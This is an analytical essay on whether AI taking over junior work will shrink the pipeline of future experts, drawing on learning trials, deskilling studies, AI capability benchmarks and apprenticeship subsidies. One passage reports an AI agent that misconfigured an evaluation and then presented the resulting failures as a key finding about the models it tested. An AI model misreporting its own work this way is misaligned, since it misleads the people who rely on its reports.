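Ide considers this case in an extension of his model. If machines first take over the tasks from which novices learn nothing, output rises and long-run growth doesn't slow. Growth may even speed up if experts then have time for more projects. It slows only once machines take over the tasks novices do learn from, and only if experts don't take on enough extra projects to compensate. A firm could therefore automate junior work for years before further automation began to harm its training. Ide notes that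 there is no systematic evidence on which kind of task AI is taking over first.

Contact with experts may matter more than the tasks themselves, which fits the finding that young software engineers benefit most from working near colleagues. Matt Beane's studies of surgery suggest that trainees need to take part as well as watch. Robotic systems let senior surgeons do more of an operation without help, so trainees got less practice, and some qualified without important skills. These trainees still had hospital posts, so a count of junior jobs would not have shown the problem.

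People can also practise on work that no client needs, as pilots do in simulators. They could learn this way, but the practice would not bring in the income that used to pay for their training. Practising with AI may not be enough, since Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people randomly assigned to use AI picked up fewer skills.

### Could AI make training cheaper?

AI could reduce the cost of teaching by answering beginners' questions and checking their drafts. Suppose it cuts that cost in the invented example from $20,000 to $5,000 a year. The novice's work, now worth $5,000, would just cover her teaching, leaving her nothing to live on. Even free teaching would leave her $23,000 short, because most of the gap comes from the lost value of her work.

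AI that makes a novice's own work more valuable would help much more. If she could use it to do something worth $50,000 that AI couldn't do alone, the original arrangement would work again. Rayo hopes for this outcome, in which juniors start on more advanced work and still have plenty to learn.

Novices might also get better teaching when there are fewer of them. If an expert has four novices and half of them learn her skills, she produces two successors. With only three, she can give each more attention, so 80% might learn, and she would produce 2.4 successors on average. In another extension of Ide's model, automation raises long-run growth when this effect is strong enough. But if novices learn a lot from one another, having fewer of them makes the loss worse.

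### Would firms that need successors keep training?

A law firm whose partners are about to retire needs to replace them. It can hire from other firms only as long as those firms are training novices, and every firm would like others to pay for that training.

Still, Becker's problem is less severe in practice than in theory. Changing jobs is hard for workers, and a firm knows better than its rivals which of its juniors are good. So it can often keep an expert while paying her less than she would be worth to another firm. Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used this kind of argument in 1998 to explain why German firms paid for apprentices to learn general skills. Some of what juniors learn, such as how to deal with a particular client, is also worth little to other firms.

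In the invented example, a firm that covered the novice's living costs itself would lose $43,000 a year on her, or $129,000 over three years. If half of its novices stay for ten years afterwards, and each is worth $30,000 a year more to the firm than it pays her, the average return is $150,000 per novice. That is just enough to make training worthwhile if we ignore interest. If they stay for only five years, the return is $75,000 and the firm loses money.

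Firms with loyal staff are therefore the most likely to keep training novices, along with employers so large that a shortage of trained workers would affect them directly. But these firms have to wait more than a decade for a return, and they may not want to invest if they expect AI to be doing the senior work by then.

So far, even the US firms that adopted generative AI still hire juniors, though fewer than before. Firms' reasons to train juniors therefore seem to be weakening gradually rather than collapsing, although most of these firms have used AI for only a few years.

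### Pay when experts are scarce

If firms train too few novices, their existing experts benefit first. Suppose total income is 100 and labour's share is 60%, with ten experts earning 3 each and 20 other workers earning 1.5 each. A generation later, there are only eight experts, because two people who would have become experts do ordinary work instead.

If total income and each group's total pay stay the same, an expert now earns 3.75, up 25%, and every other worker earns about 1.36, down 9%. Labour's share is still 60%, but experts earn 2.75 times as much as other workers instead of twice as much. In reality, total income would probably be lower too, because the economy has lost two experts.

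The effect of having fewer experts on labour's share depends on how easily firms can manage without them. If nothing else can do their work, clients will pay much more for it, and the experts' total pay will rise even though there are fewer of them. If AI can do much of it, firms will use AI instead of paying more, and some of the experts' income will go to the owners of capital, which would also lower labour's share.

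Beginners' starting pay could be a misleading guide to how they are doing. In the low-learning situation that Afrouzi and colleagues describe, beginners earn more at first than in the high-learning one but are worse off over their lifetimes.

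## Do people who learn a job with AI become skilled?

Firms that still take on novices now often give them AI to work with. A junior analyst who builds a financial model with AI may produce a better model than she could alone. She may also learn from doing so, so that her next model is better even without AI. A senior colleague who stops building models by hand may get worse at it. Researchers can detect the first effect by comparing work done with and without AI. They can detect the other two only by testing people without AI after they have worked with it.

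People often do better work with AI without learning much from it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites research on consultants with no technical background who could do data science tasks with AI, but not once they lost access to it. Even workers who will always have AI need to notice when it is wrong, and a test without AI is a reasonable guide to whether they can.

### Programmers learning a new tool

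Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They paid 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing a message every second while other functions run. Half of the programmers could use an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

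The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks (Shen and Tamkin report 17%). The AI users weren't significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, whereas four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing those errors.

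They also watched recordings of people using the assistant and found six ways of working with it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
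| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The group without AI averaged about two-thirds on the quiz and took about 23 minutes. People who had AI write everything finished three or four minutes sooner but scored more than 25 percentage points lower. People who asked only about concepts learned about as much as they would have without AI. The two people at the top of the table did better, but they are too few to support any conclusion.

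The programmers also chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood this kind of programming would find it easier to ask good questions, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. The trial shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but it can't show whether the programmers who didn't ask for explanations would have learned more if they had.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. They were learning a new tool rather than a new occupation. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, but only four people had three years of experience or less, so the trial is weak evidence about real beginners.

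### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a mathematics trial that tested whether a different chatbot design could prevent the loss. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute practice sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. A third group had a tutoring version of the same model, instructed to give hints one step at a time and not to reveal the full solution.

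KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with textbooks, but scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. Pupils with a tutoring version of the chatbot solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group, but did no better or worse on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have overestimated how much both chatbot groups had learned.

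The researchers didn't just set up the tutoring chatbot to give hints. They also gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The plain chatbot had to generate its own answers. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of getting hints from the benefit of getting accurate help.

### Trials in which students learned more

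Several newer trials have found that students learn more with AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that teachers designed for their own courses, mostly in subjects like statistics and data analysis. The trial covered 55 classes and 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared changes in results on exams that students took without AI.

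Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations if each class counts equally and by 0.32 if each student does. That would move a student from the middle of the class to between the 60th and 63rd percentile. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first extends down to 0.02. Most of the teachers built tools that made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. That fits the results from Turkey, but this trial was too small to show which kinds of tool worked. The teachers who started first also had technical support and spent time rethinking their courses, which might have helped students even without AI.

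*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and measured how much they improved on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The researchers counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so one kind of tutor could still be modestly better.

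Students can also learn from an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI then scored 63.5% on a short test without it, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later they scored 53.9% and the others 50.0%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Leaving out students who admitted doing so cuts the immediate gain by almost half, but nobody broke the rules in the second session.

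As with the programmers, the results varied with how students used the AI. Of the students who used it, about 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and the rest did both. The students who had AI do the work submitted better essays than the group without AI, but this advantage was gone when they wrote another essay unaided a week later. These students too chose how to use AI, and there were very few of them.

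Across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The harm in Turkey is therefore not typical of these experiments, many of which tested AI designed or restricted for teaching.

A trial at the University of Minnesota is closer to professional work. About 100 law students used AI either from the start of a legal assignment or only to edit at the end, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early did better on later work, even after losing access to it. Part of this advantage may come from a better start on the assignment rather than greater skill. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and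 that the long-term effects of relying on AI are still unknown.

### Customer support

The best evidence of learning on the job comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who provided support for a large software company. The company introduced an AI tool to different agents at different times. The tool ran on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and suggested replies during customer chats, which agents could edit or ignore.

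With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no measurable gain and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents started at about 1.8 problems an hour. Those with AI reached 2.5 in two months, while those without it took eight to ten.

The company trained the tool on its top agents' conversations, so the tool's suggestions may have passed on some of their tacit knowledge, such as which question to ask first when a customer is confused. Managers' earlier coaching was easy to improve on. They had reviewed a few conversations a week with each agent, and often said little more than that the agent should be quicker.

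To find out whether agents had learned anything, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond looked at periods when the software crashed. Agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during a crash than before they got it. After three months, they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely.

This test is weaker than it first seems. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during crashes than before the AI tool arrived, but only 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. The larger drop during crashes is more likely to reflect different chats, perhaps because customers had simpler problems, than agents working faster without the AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond acknowledge this possibility and describe the estimates as noisy. They could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

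Novices don't always learn the most from working with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by David Autor and co-authors in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers did better unaided work after using it, but junior lawyers didn't. A senior lawyer can probably tell which parts of an AI draft are worth copying. A new support agent needs less judgement to learn from an AI suggestion, because they can see from the customer's reaction within a minute or so whether it worked. A junior patent lawyer may wait years to find out whether a patent holds up.

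### Do experts lose skills they already have?

A study of Polish doctors is the most widely cited evidence that experts can lose skills by using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four clinics in Poland introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

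A fall of six percentage points is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics room to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

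The results with AI also cast doubt on the idea that doctors had lost skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used AI. The same group had found them in 28.4% of examinations a few months earlier, before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If patients and working conditions had stayed the same, we would expect detection with AI to have risen well above 28.4%. Busier doctors or healthier patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI.

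Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors who were below their best. That is possible, but a lapse in attention is not a loss of skill, and might disappear soon after a doctor stopped using AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time in which to lose skill. The study also provides no evidence about trainees, who have fewer habits to fall back on.

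Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this is also true of office work, an accountant who relies on AI might still know how to make every entry in the books but be slower to notice one that makes no sense.

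### Juniors who never get the work

All of these studies cover people who had work to do. Some juniors now have less work because new tools let senior colleagues manage without them. Surgical robots had this effect before generative AI. A senior surgeon at the console controls all the instruments and no longer needs a trainee to help handle them, even though the robot makes no decisions.

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes how a minority of surgical trainees became skilled despite getting less practice. They concentrated on robotic surgery early, to the detriment of their wider training. They also rehearsed on simulators, studied recordings of operations, and looked for chances to operate with less supervision than they were supposed to have. These methods worked for those trainees, but hospitals could not reasonably recommend them to everyone.

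*Learning to Work with Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2019) describes a similar separation that Callen Anthony observed at an investment bank. Senior partners interpreted valuations that software had helped to produce, while junior analysts only collected the raw reports and passed them on. This was efficient and protected clients from beginners' mistakes, but it kept the analysts from doing the part of the job that needed judgement.

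New technology can also give juniors an advantage, because they often understand it first. *Inverted Apprenticeship* (Beane and Anthony, 2024) examines how senior people learn new technology from their juniors while protecting their own position. AI may weaken this advantage, because senior people can ask an AI model how to use it.

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. Most of the senior engineers said they now did routine coding and debugging themselves with AI instead of passing it to juniors. One start-up founder had let many junior engineers go the year before and saw no effect on the company's output. He asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" Yet he had learned the trade himself by doing that kind of routine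 work as a part-time developer.

An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, but now with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at large companies may protect junior work, while start-ups assign it to whoever can do it most cheaply. This is only a hypothesis, since it is based on two engineers from large companies and two from start-ups.

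The students said they got good results more easily than before but understood less. One had taken two related courses, and AI could do the assignments in only one of them. He got the same grade in both but felt he had learned far more in the course where it couldn't. He had tried to do without AI but gave up because classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect scores. Another student said that AI had shown her only good examples, so she didn't know what to avoid. A senior engineer described seniority in nearly the same way, as knowing how work should not be done.

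The researchers interviewed fourteen people from their own networks, so the study can't show how common any of this is. None of the students had started a career in software, so their accounts describe learning at university rather than at work. The interviews are more useful for explaining how juniors could lose practice without anyone intending it. For example, when a senior engineer uses AI to fix a fault in ten minutes, a beginner loses the chance to spend a day working on it.

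### When do people learn from working with AI?

The trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Contractor and Reyes reached opposite results, even though both used GPT-4o and gave people 35 minutes. One likely reason is that the participants had different goals. The undergraduates knew that their main task was to learn, and they were paid according to how well they did. The programmers earned a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. A junior employee with a deadline and a manager who sees only the finished work is in much the same position as the programmers. Students' gains with AI may therefore not carry over to offices unless employers give juniors a reason and the time to understand what they hand in.

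People also seem to learn more when they find out quickly whether the AI's answer was good. This may explain why support agents who followed suggestions closely seemed to learn most, while programmers who copied the AI's code learned little. The agents still had to run the conversation and could see how the customer reacted. The programmers' code usually worked the first time, so they had nothing to investigate. Making people try a problem before they see the AI's answer could have a similar benefit, because they can compare that answer with their own.

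Both explanations come from comparing trials that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested them directly. A law firm could do so by giving all its new lawyers the same AI and randomly choosing half to explain each draft to a senior colleague before sending it to the client.

Almost all of this evidence covers a short period. Shen and Tamkin tested people within about an hour, and Contractor and Reyes after a week. Li and colleagues measured exam results at the end of a term, but observed few classes using the tools a second or third time. The study of support agents followed most people for months rather than years, and people learn that job much faster than law or surgery. ChatGPT is four years old, so nobody who began their career using it has had time to become a partner in a law firm.

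In these trials, GPT-3 suggested replies and GPT-4o wrote short pieces of code, while current AI agents can complete whole projects from a single instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, because writing a question made the programmers think about the problem. Better models should also be better teachers, but only for people who ask them to teach. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to give some new employees AI from their first day and others only after a year or two, then keep testing both groups without it until they reached senior posts.

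## Will AI do senior work before experts run short?

Hiring fewer novices does a profession little harm at first, because the missing people would still have been beginners. The harm comes years later, when they would have been senior. If AI can do senior work by then, the profession won't need them, although the remaining experts' pay may collapse, as it does in some models of full automation. If AI can't, the profession will be short of experts and will need many years to train more.

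A profession of 100,000 people whose careers all last 40 years needs 2,500 entrants a year to replace those who retire. Suppose entry falls by a fifth, to 2,000 a year, from 2023 to 2027 and then recovers.

| | Without the dip | With the dip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profession, end of 2027 | 100,000 | 97,500 | −2.5% |
| People with 5 to 10 years' experience, end of 2032 | 12,500 | 10,000 | −20% |
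| People with 15 to 20 years' experience, end of 2042 | 12,500 | 10,000 | −20% |

Few people would notice a 2.5% fall in headcount. But if the profession usually picks its leaders from people with 15 to 20 years' experience, it will have a fifth fewer likely candidates in 2042.

The profession could cope with a dip this short. If everyone retired a year later, the profession would gain 2,500 experienced people, the same number the dip removed. Firms could also promote some people early. These remedies stop working if entry stays low. After 15 years at 2,000 entrants a year, the profession would be missing 7,500 people, and after 40 years it would have shrunk to 80,000.

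To prevent the shortages in the table, AI would have to be able to do mid-level work by about 2032 and leaders' work by about 2042.

### Progress on long tasks

Those dates look easy to meet if recent progress continues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

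At that pace, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, after just over six doublings, or about 22 months. AI could therefore succeed at half of the year-long software projects it attempts by autumn 2028.

Errors in METR's measurements would probably not move that date far. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but an error that large would delay the year-long horizon by only about four months. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could change.

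*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early progress may therefore have looked faster than it was. This matters less for the recent trend, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, and above that length each doubling seems to be about equally hard.

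A more serious problem is that senior work differs from junior work in more than length. A law partner may decide in ten minutes whether a client should sue, but that decision draws on twenty years of cases. METR's horizon covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Such training is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm.

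METR also tried tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on test design, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

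### Results on real work

AI does considerably worse on the tasks that companies need done. OpenAI studied its own researchers' use of AI agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They were good at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

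A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be only about a year behind METR's.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that it is growing much more slowly than that. Naam compares company data with benchmark horizons at a success rate of 80%, which is closer to what an employer would want. The figures imply that, at that rate, agents can do real research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability. The data on growth at OpenAI cover only June to October, a short period for judging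 a trend.

Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders score the results against the standards Epoch expects of its staff, and Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that met all of them.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

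A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the job, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from the October round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A senior researcher would be expected to catch that kind of mistake in a junior's work.

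Epoch's test also understates progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task that AI masters, the test will contain only tasks that AI fails, however much AI improves. The best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although the two rounds may not be fully comparable. In an earlier test, AI failed all of Epoch researcher Anson Ho's own tasks, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

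AI's success rate on freelance work is also low but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

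AI therefore still falls short of the standard for much ordinary professional work, let alone senior work. But 2042 is sixteen years away, and we can't confidently predict that AI will still fail these tests then. A shortage of mid-level people in the early 2030s is more plausible than a shortage of experts in 2042, especially in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

### Will people still have to check AI's work?

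Even if AI does most of the work, experienced people may have to check it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that AI lowers the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes experts' time. Expertise then becomes scarcer as AI produces more.

Suppose a junior lawyer takes ten hours to draft a contract and a senior lawyer takes one hour to check it. AI then takes over the drafting, and clients order three times as many contracts because each one costs less.

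| | Contracts | Junior hours | Senior hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI drafts, and seniors check every contract | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| AI drafts and checks, and seniors check one in five | 300 | 0 | 60 |

If seniors check everything, the firm needs three times as much senior time but has no work left for training new seniors. The firm needs fewer seniors than before if AI also does most of the checking. Whether expertise becomes scarcer depends on whether output grows faster than the share of checking done by people shrinks.

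Some checking is easy to automate. Software can test whether a program runs, or look up whether a court case cited in a brief exists. These checks also make it easier to train AI to do the work. Where they don't exist, current models judge work unreliably. In Epoch's November test, they rated their own output above better work by people. So the work AI learns most slowly is probably also the work people will have to check for longest.

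Experts could also stop checking because it no longer pays, even if AI still makes mistakes. In the model in Cao's *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), checking is worthwhile only if

reliability of the check × difference in value between careful and careless work > cost of the check

A check's reliability runs from 0, when it can't tell careful work from careless work, to 1, when it always can. Suppose a carefully researched market report is worth $1,000 to a client, a careless AI-generated one is worth $600, and a check costs $100. If reliability is 0.5, a check is worth half the $400 difference, or $200, so the client pays for it. If AI reports become so polished that reliability drops to 0.2, a check is worth only $80, and the client stops checking.

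All reports then sell for the same price. If half of them are careful, that price is $800, the average value. Researchers who need $850 to cover the cost of careful work give up, so the average value falls, and the price falls with it towards $600.

A shortage of experts would make this more likely by raising the cost of checking. At a reliability of 0.3, a check is worth $120, so the client would pay $100 for one but not $150. Cao warns that hiring fewer juniors could eventually have this effect even in fields where checking still works well, such as medicine.

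Some evidence suggests that checking breaks down when reviewers have too much to read. Cao cites a study by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text. It examined 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and found invented citations in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers without noticing. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, considered ending their rewards for reporting security flaws after the share of valid reports fell to about 5%. Lawyers, by contrast, still check AI-generated briefs because courts punish those who submit invented cases.

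These examples fit the first half of Cao's argument, that people check less when the benefit is small relative to the cost. They don't show that skilled people are leaving because careful work no longer pays.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten.

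Demand for radiologists grew instead. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about timing but not direction.

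Mousa gives several reasons why radiologists kept their jobs. AI that did well on test images often did worse in hospitals, where scanners and patients vary more. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to let software work without a doctor. In one study, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as advising other doctors and supervising examinations. When scans became faster to read, doctors ordered more of them.

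The gap between how radiology software performed on test images and in hospitals resembles the gap between how AI models perform on METR's tasks and on Epoch's. But most radiology software of that period could detect only a few conditions, while current models can attempt almost any office task. So radiology is good evidence that success on tests is a poor reason to stop training people, but weaker evidence about how long trained people will be needed.

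Following Hinton's advice would have done far more damage than the dip in the first example. If the imaginary profession of 100,000 had taken on nobody for five years, it would have lost 12,500 people, or one in eight, and would have had nobody in one five-year band of experience. Hospitals could not have filled that gap quickly, because US radiologists train for at least five years after medical school.

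### How long does training have to stay useful?

Training can be worthwhile even if AI eventually replaces the expert. In the earlier invented example, three years of training cost $129,000 once AI could do the novice's routine work, and raised her pay by $20,000 a year afterwards. Ignoring interest, she would earn back the cost about six and a half years after finishing. If she started in January 2027, that would be the middle of 2036, provided AI hadn't taken over her work before then.

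If the only possible outcomes were instead a full thirty-year career and immediate replacement by AI at the end of her training, the possible gain would be $600,000. Training would then be worth the cost if her chance of a full career were above about 22%. Both calculations leave out the benefit to the novices she would later teach. In Ide's model, long-run growth depends on that benefit.

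## What could keep novices becoming experts?

Training a novice can be worthwhile even when neither she nor her firm can afford it, as in the earlier invented example, where AI took over her routine work and left her $43,000 a year short. Taxpayers or other employers could cover the gap, or she could pay for her training later out of her higher earnings. Her firm could also change her job so that she learns more from it.

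### Subsidies for hiring beginners

A hiring subsidy makes up for the lost value of a beginner's work. Its main weakness is that governments can't tell which firms would have hired a beginner anyway, so they pay those firms too. If a government pays $10,000 for each of 100 beginners hired, and firms would have hired 60 of them anyway, each of the 40 extra hires costs the government $25,000.

Australia subsidised apprentices' wages on a large scale from October 2020 to June 2022. Employers who took on an apprentice or trainee could claim half of that person's wages for a year, up to A$28,000, and smaller amounts for two more years. The Australian Treasury's *Rapid evaluation of a COVID-era apprentice wage subsidy program* (2024) used data from 2006 to 2019 to predict how many people would have started an apprenticeship or traineeship without the scheme. It estimates that the subsidy added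 191,000 starts out of about 466,000, so about 59% of the places would have existed anyway. Each extra start cost about A$40,000. Because many apprentices drop out, each extra completed apprenticeship is expected to cost about A$80,000.

The scheme was most open to abuse in office jobs, which are also the jobs most exposed to AI. The number of people starting apprenticeships as office managers grew more than sixfold. Some employers signed up existing staff just to claim the money, and at one accounting firm all but one of the employees began an apprenticeship in workplace health and safety. Abuse was harder in trades such as carpentry, where apprentices usually must attend classes in person. Outside the skilled trades, apprentices who started under the scheme were about 7 percentage points more likely than earlier ones to drop out within 18 months.

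France began paying employers up to €8,000 per apprentice in July 2020, whatever qualification the apprentice was studying for. The research institute IPP attributes 80,500 of that year's 479,000 apprentice hires to the payment, which suggests that firms would have made up to 83% of the hires anyway. The share is probably lower for hires made after the payment began, because the 479,000 includes some made before July.

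England offered smaller firms £1,500 per young apprentice from 2012. Officials assumed that 22% of the places would have existed anyway, because that was the share of employers who said the grant had made no difference. Cavaglia, McNally and Overman (2020), in *Devolving Skills*, distrust this figure, partly because employers could get the grant only by declaring that they couldn't hire without it. They found that the number of young apprentices grew faster at eligible firms than at the largest firms, which weren't eligible. But at small firms the number of apprentices over 24, whom the grant didn't cover, grew faster still.

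| Scheme | Payment per apprentice | Places that would have existed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2020–2022 | Half of first-year wages, up to A$28,000, then smaller amounts | About 59% |
| France, 2020 | Up to €8,000 | Up to 83% |
| England, from 2012 | £1,500 | 22% by employers' own account, probably too low |

A small grant is cheap but may change few firms' decisions. Cavaglia and colleagues report that the English grant covered only 3% to 7% of what an apprentice cost a firm.

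Evidence from France also raises doubts about subsidising graduate jobs. *The Outcomes and Objectives of Apprenticeships in France* (Barde, Gantois and colleagues, 2025) compared apprentices with students who took the same qualification without an apprenticeship. Among those with a basic vocational certificate, 63% of apprentices had a job 18 months later, compared with 36% of the other students. At master's level, where students have more in common with junior lawyers and analysts, the difference seems to be minimal. Employers choose their apprentices, so even the large gap among certificate holders may partly reflect whom they chose.

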